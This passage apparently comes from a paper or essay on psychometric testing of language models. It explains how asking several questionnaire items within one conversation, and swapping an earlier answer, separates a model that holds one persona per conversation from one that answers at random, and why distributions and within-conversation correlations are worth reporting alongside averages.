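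Two different models could produce these answers. One takes on either an outgoing or a withdrawn character at the start of each conversation and keeps to it. The other chooses at random for every item. If the tester opens a fresh conversation for each item, as is usual at default settings, the data can't distinguish them. If the tester instead asks ten items in one conversation, the first model's total (after reverse-keyed answers are flipped) is always either 10 or 50, while the second's is usually around 30, with a standard deviation of about 6.

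Even totals of 10 and 50 are ambiguous, because the model may be matching the first answer it happened to give. The tester can check this by replacing that answer with its opposite and letting the model continue. If the other nine answers also switch, the character depended on the text of the conversation. A supporter of the superposition view would expect this, because on that view the context selects a perspective.

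Those who want a consistent assistant would regard either version of this model as a failure. But for those who want a model to represent a population in which half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, both versions match the population on each item taken separately, while a model that always answers 3 matches nobody in it. For either purpose, the tester should report how often the model gives each answer and whether its answers correlate within a conversation, not just the average.
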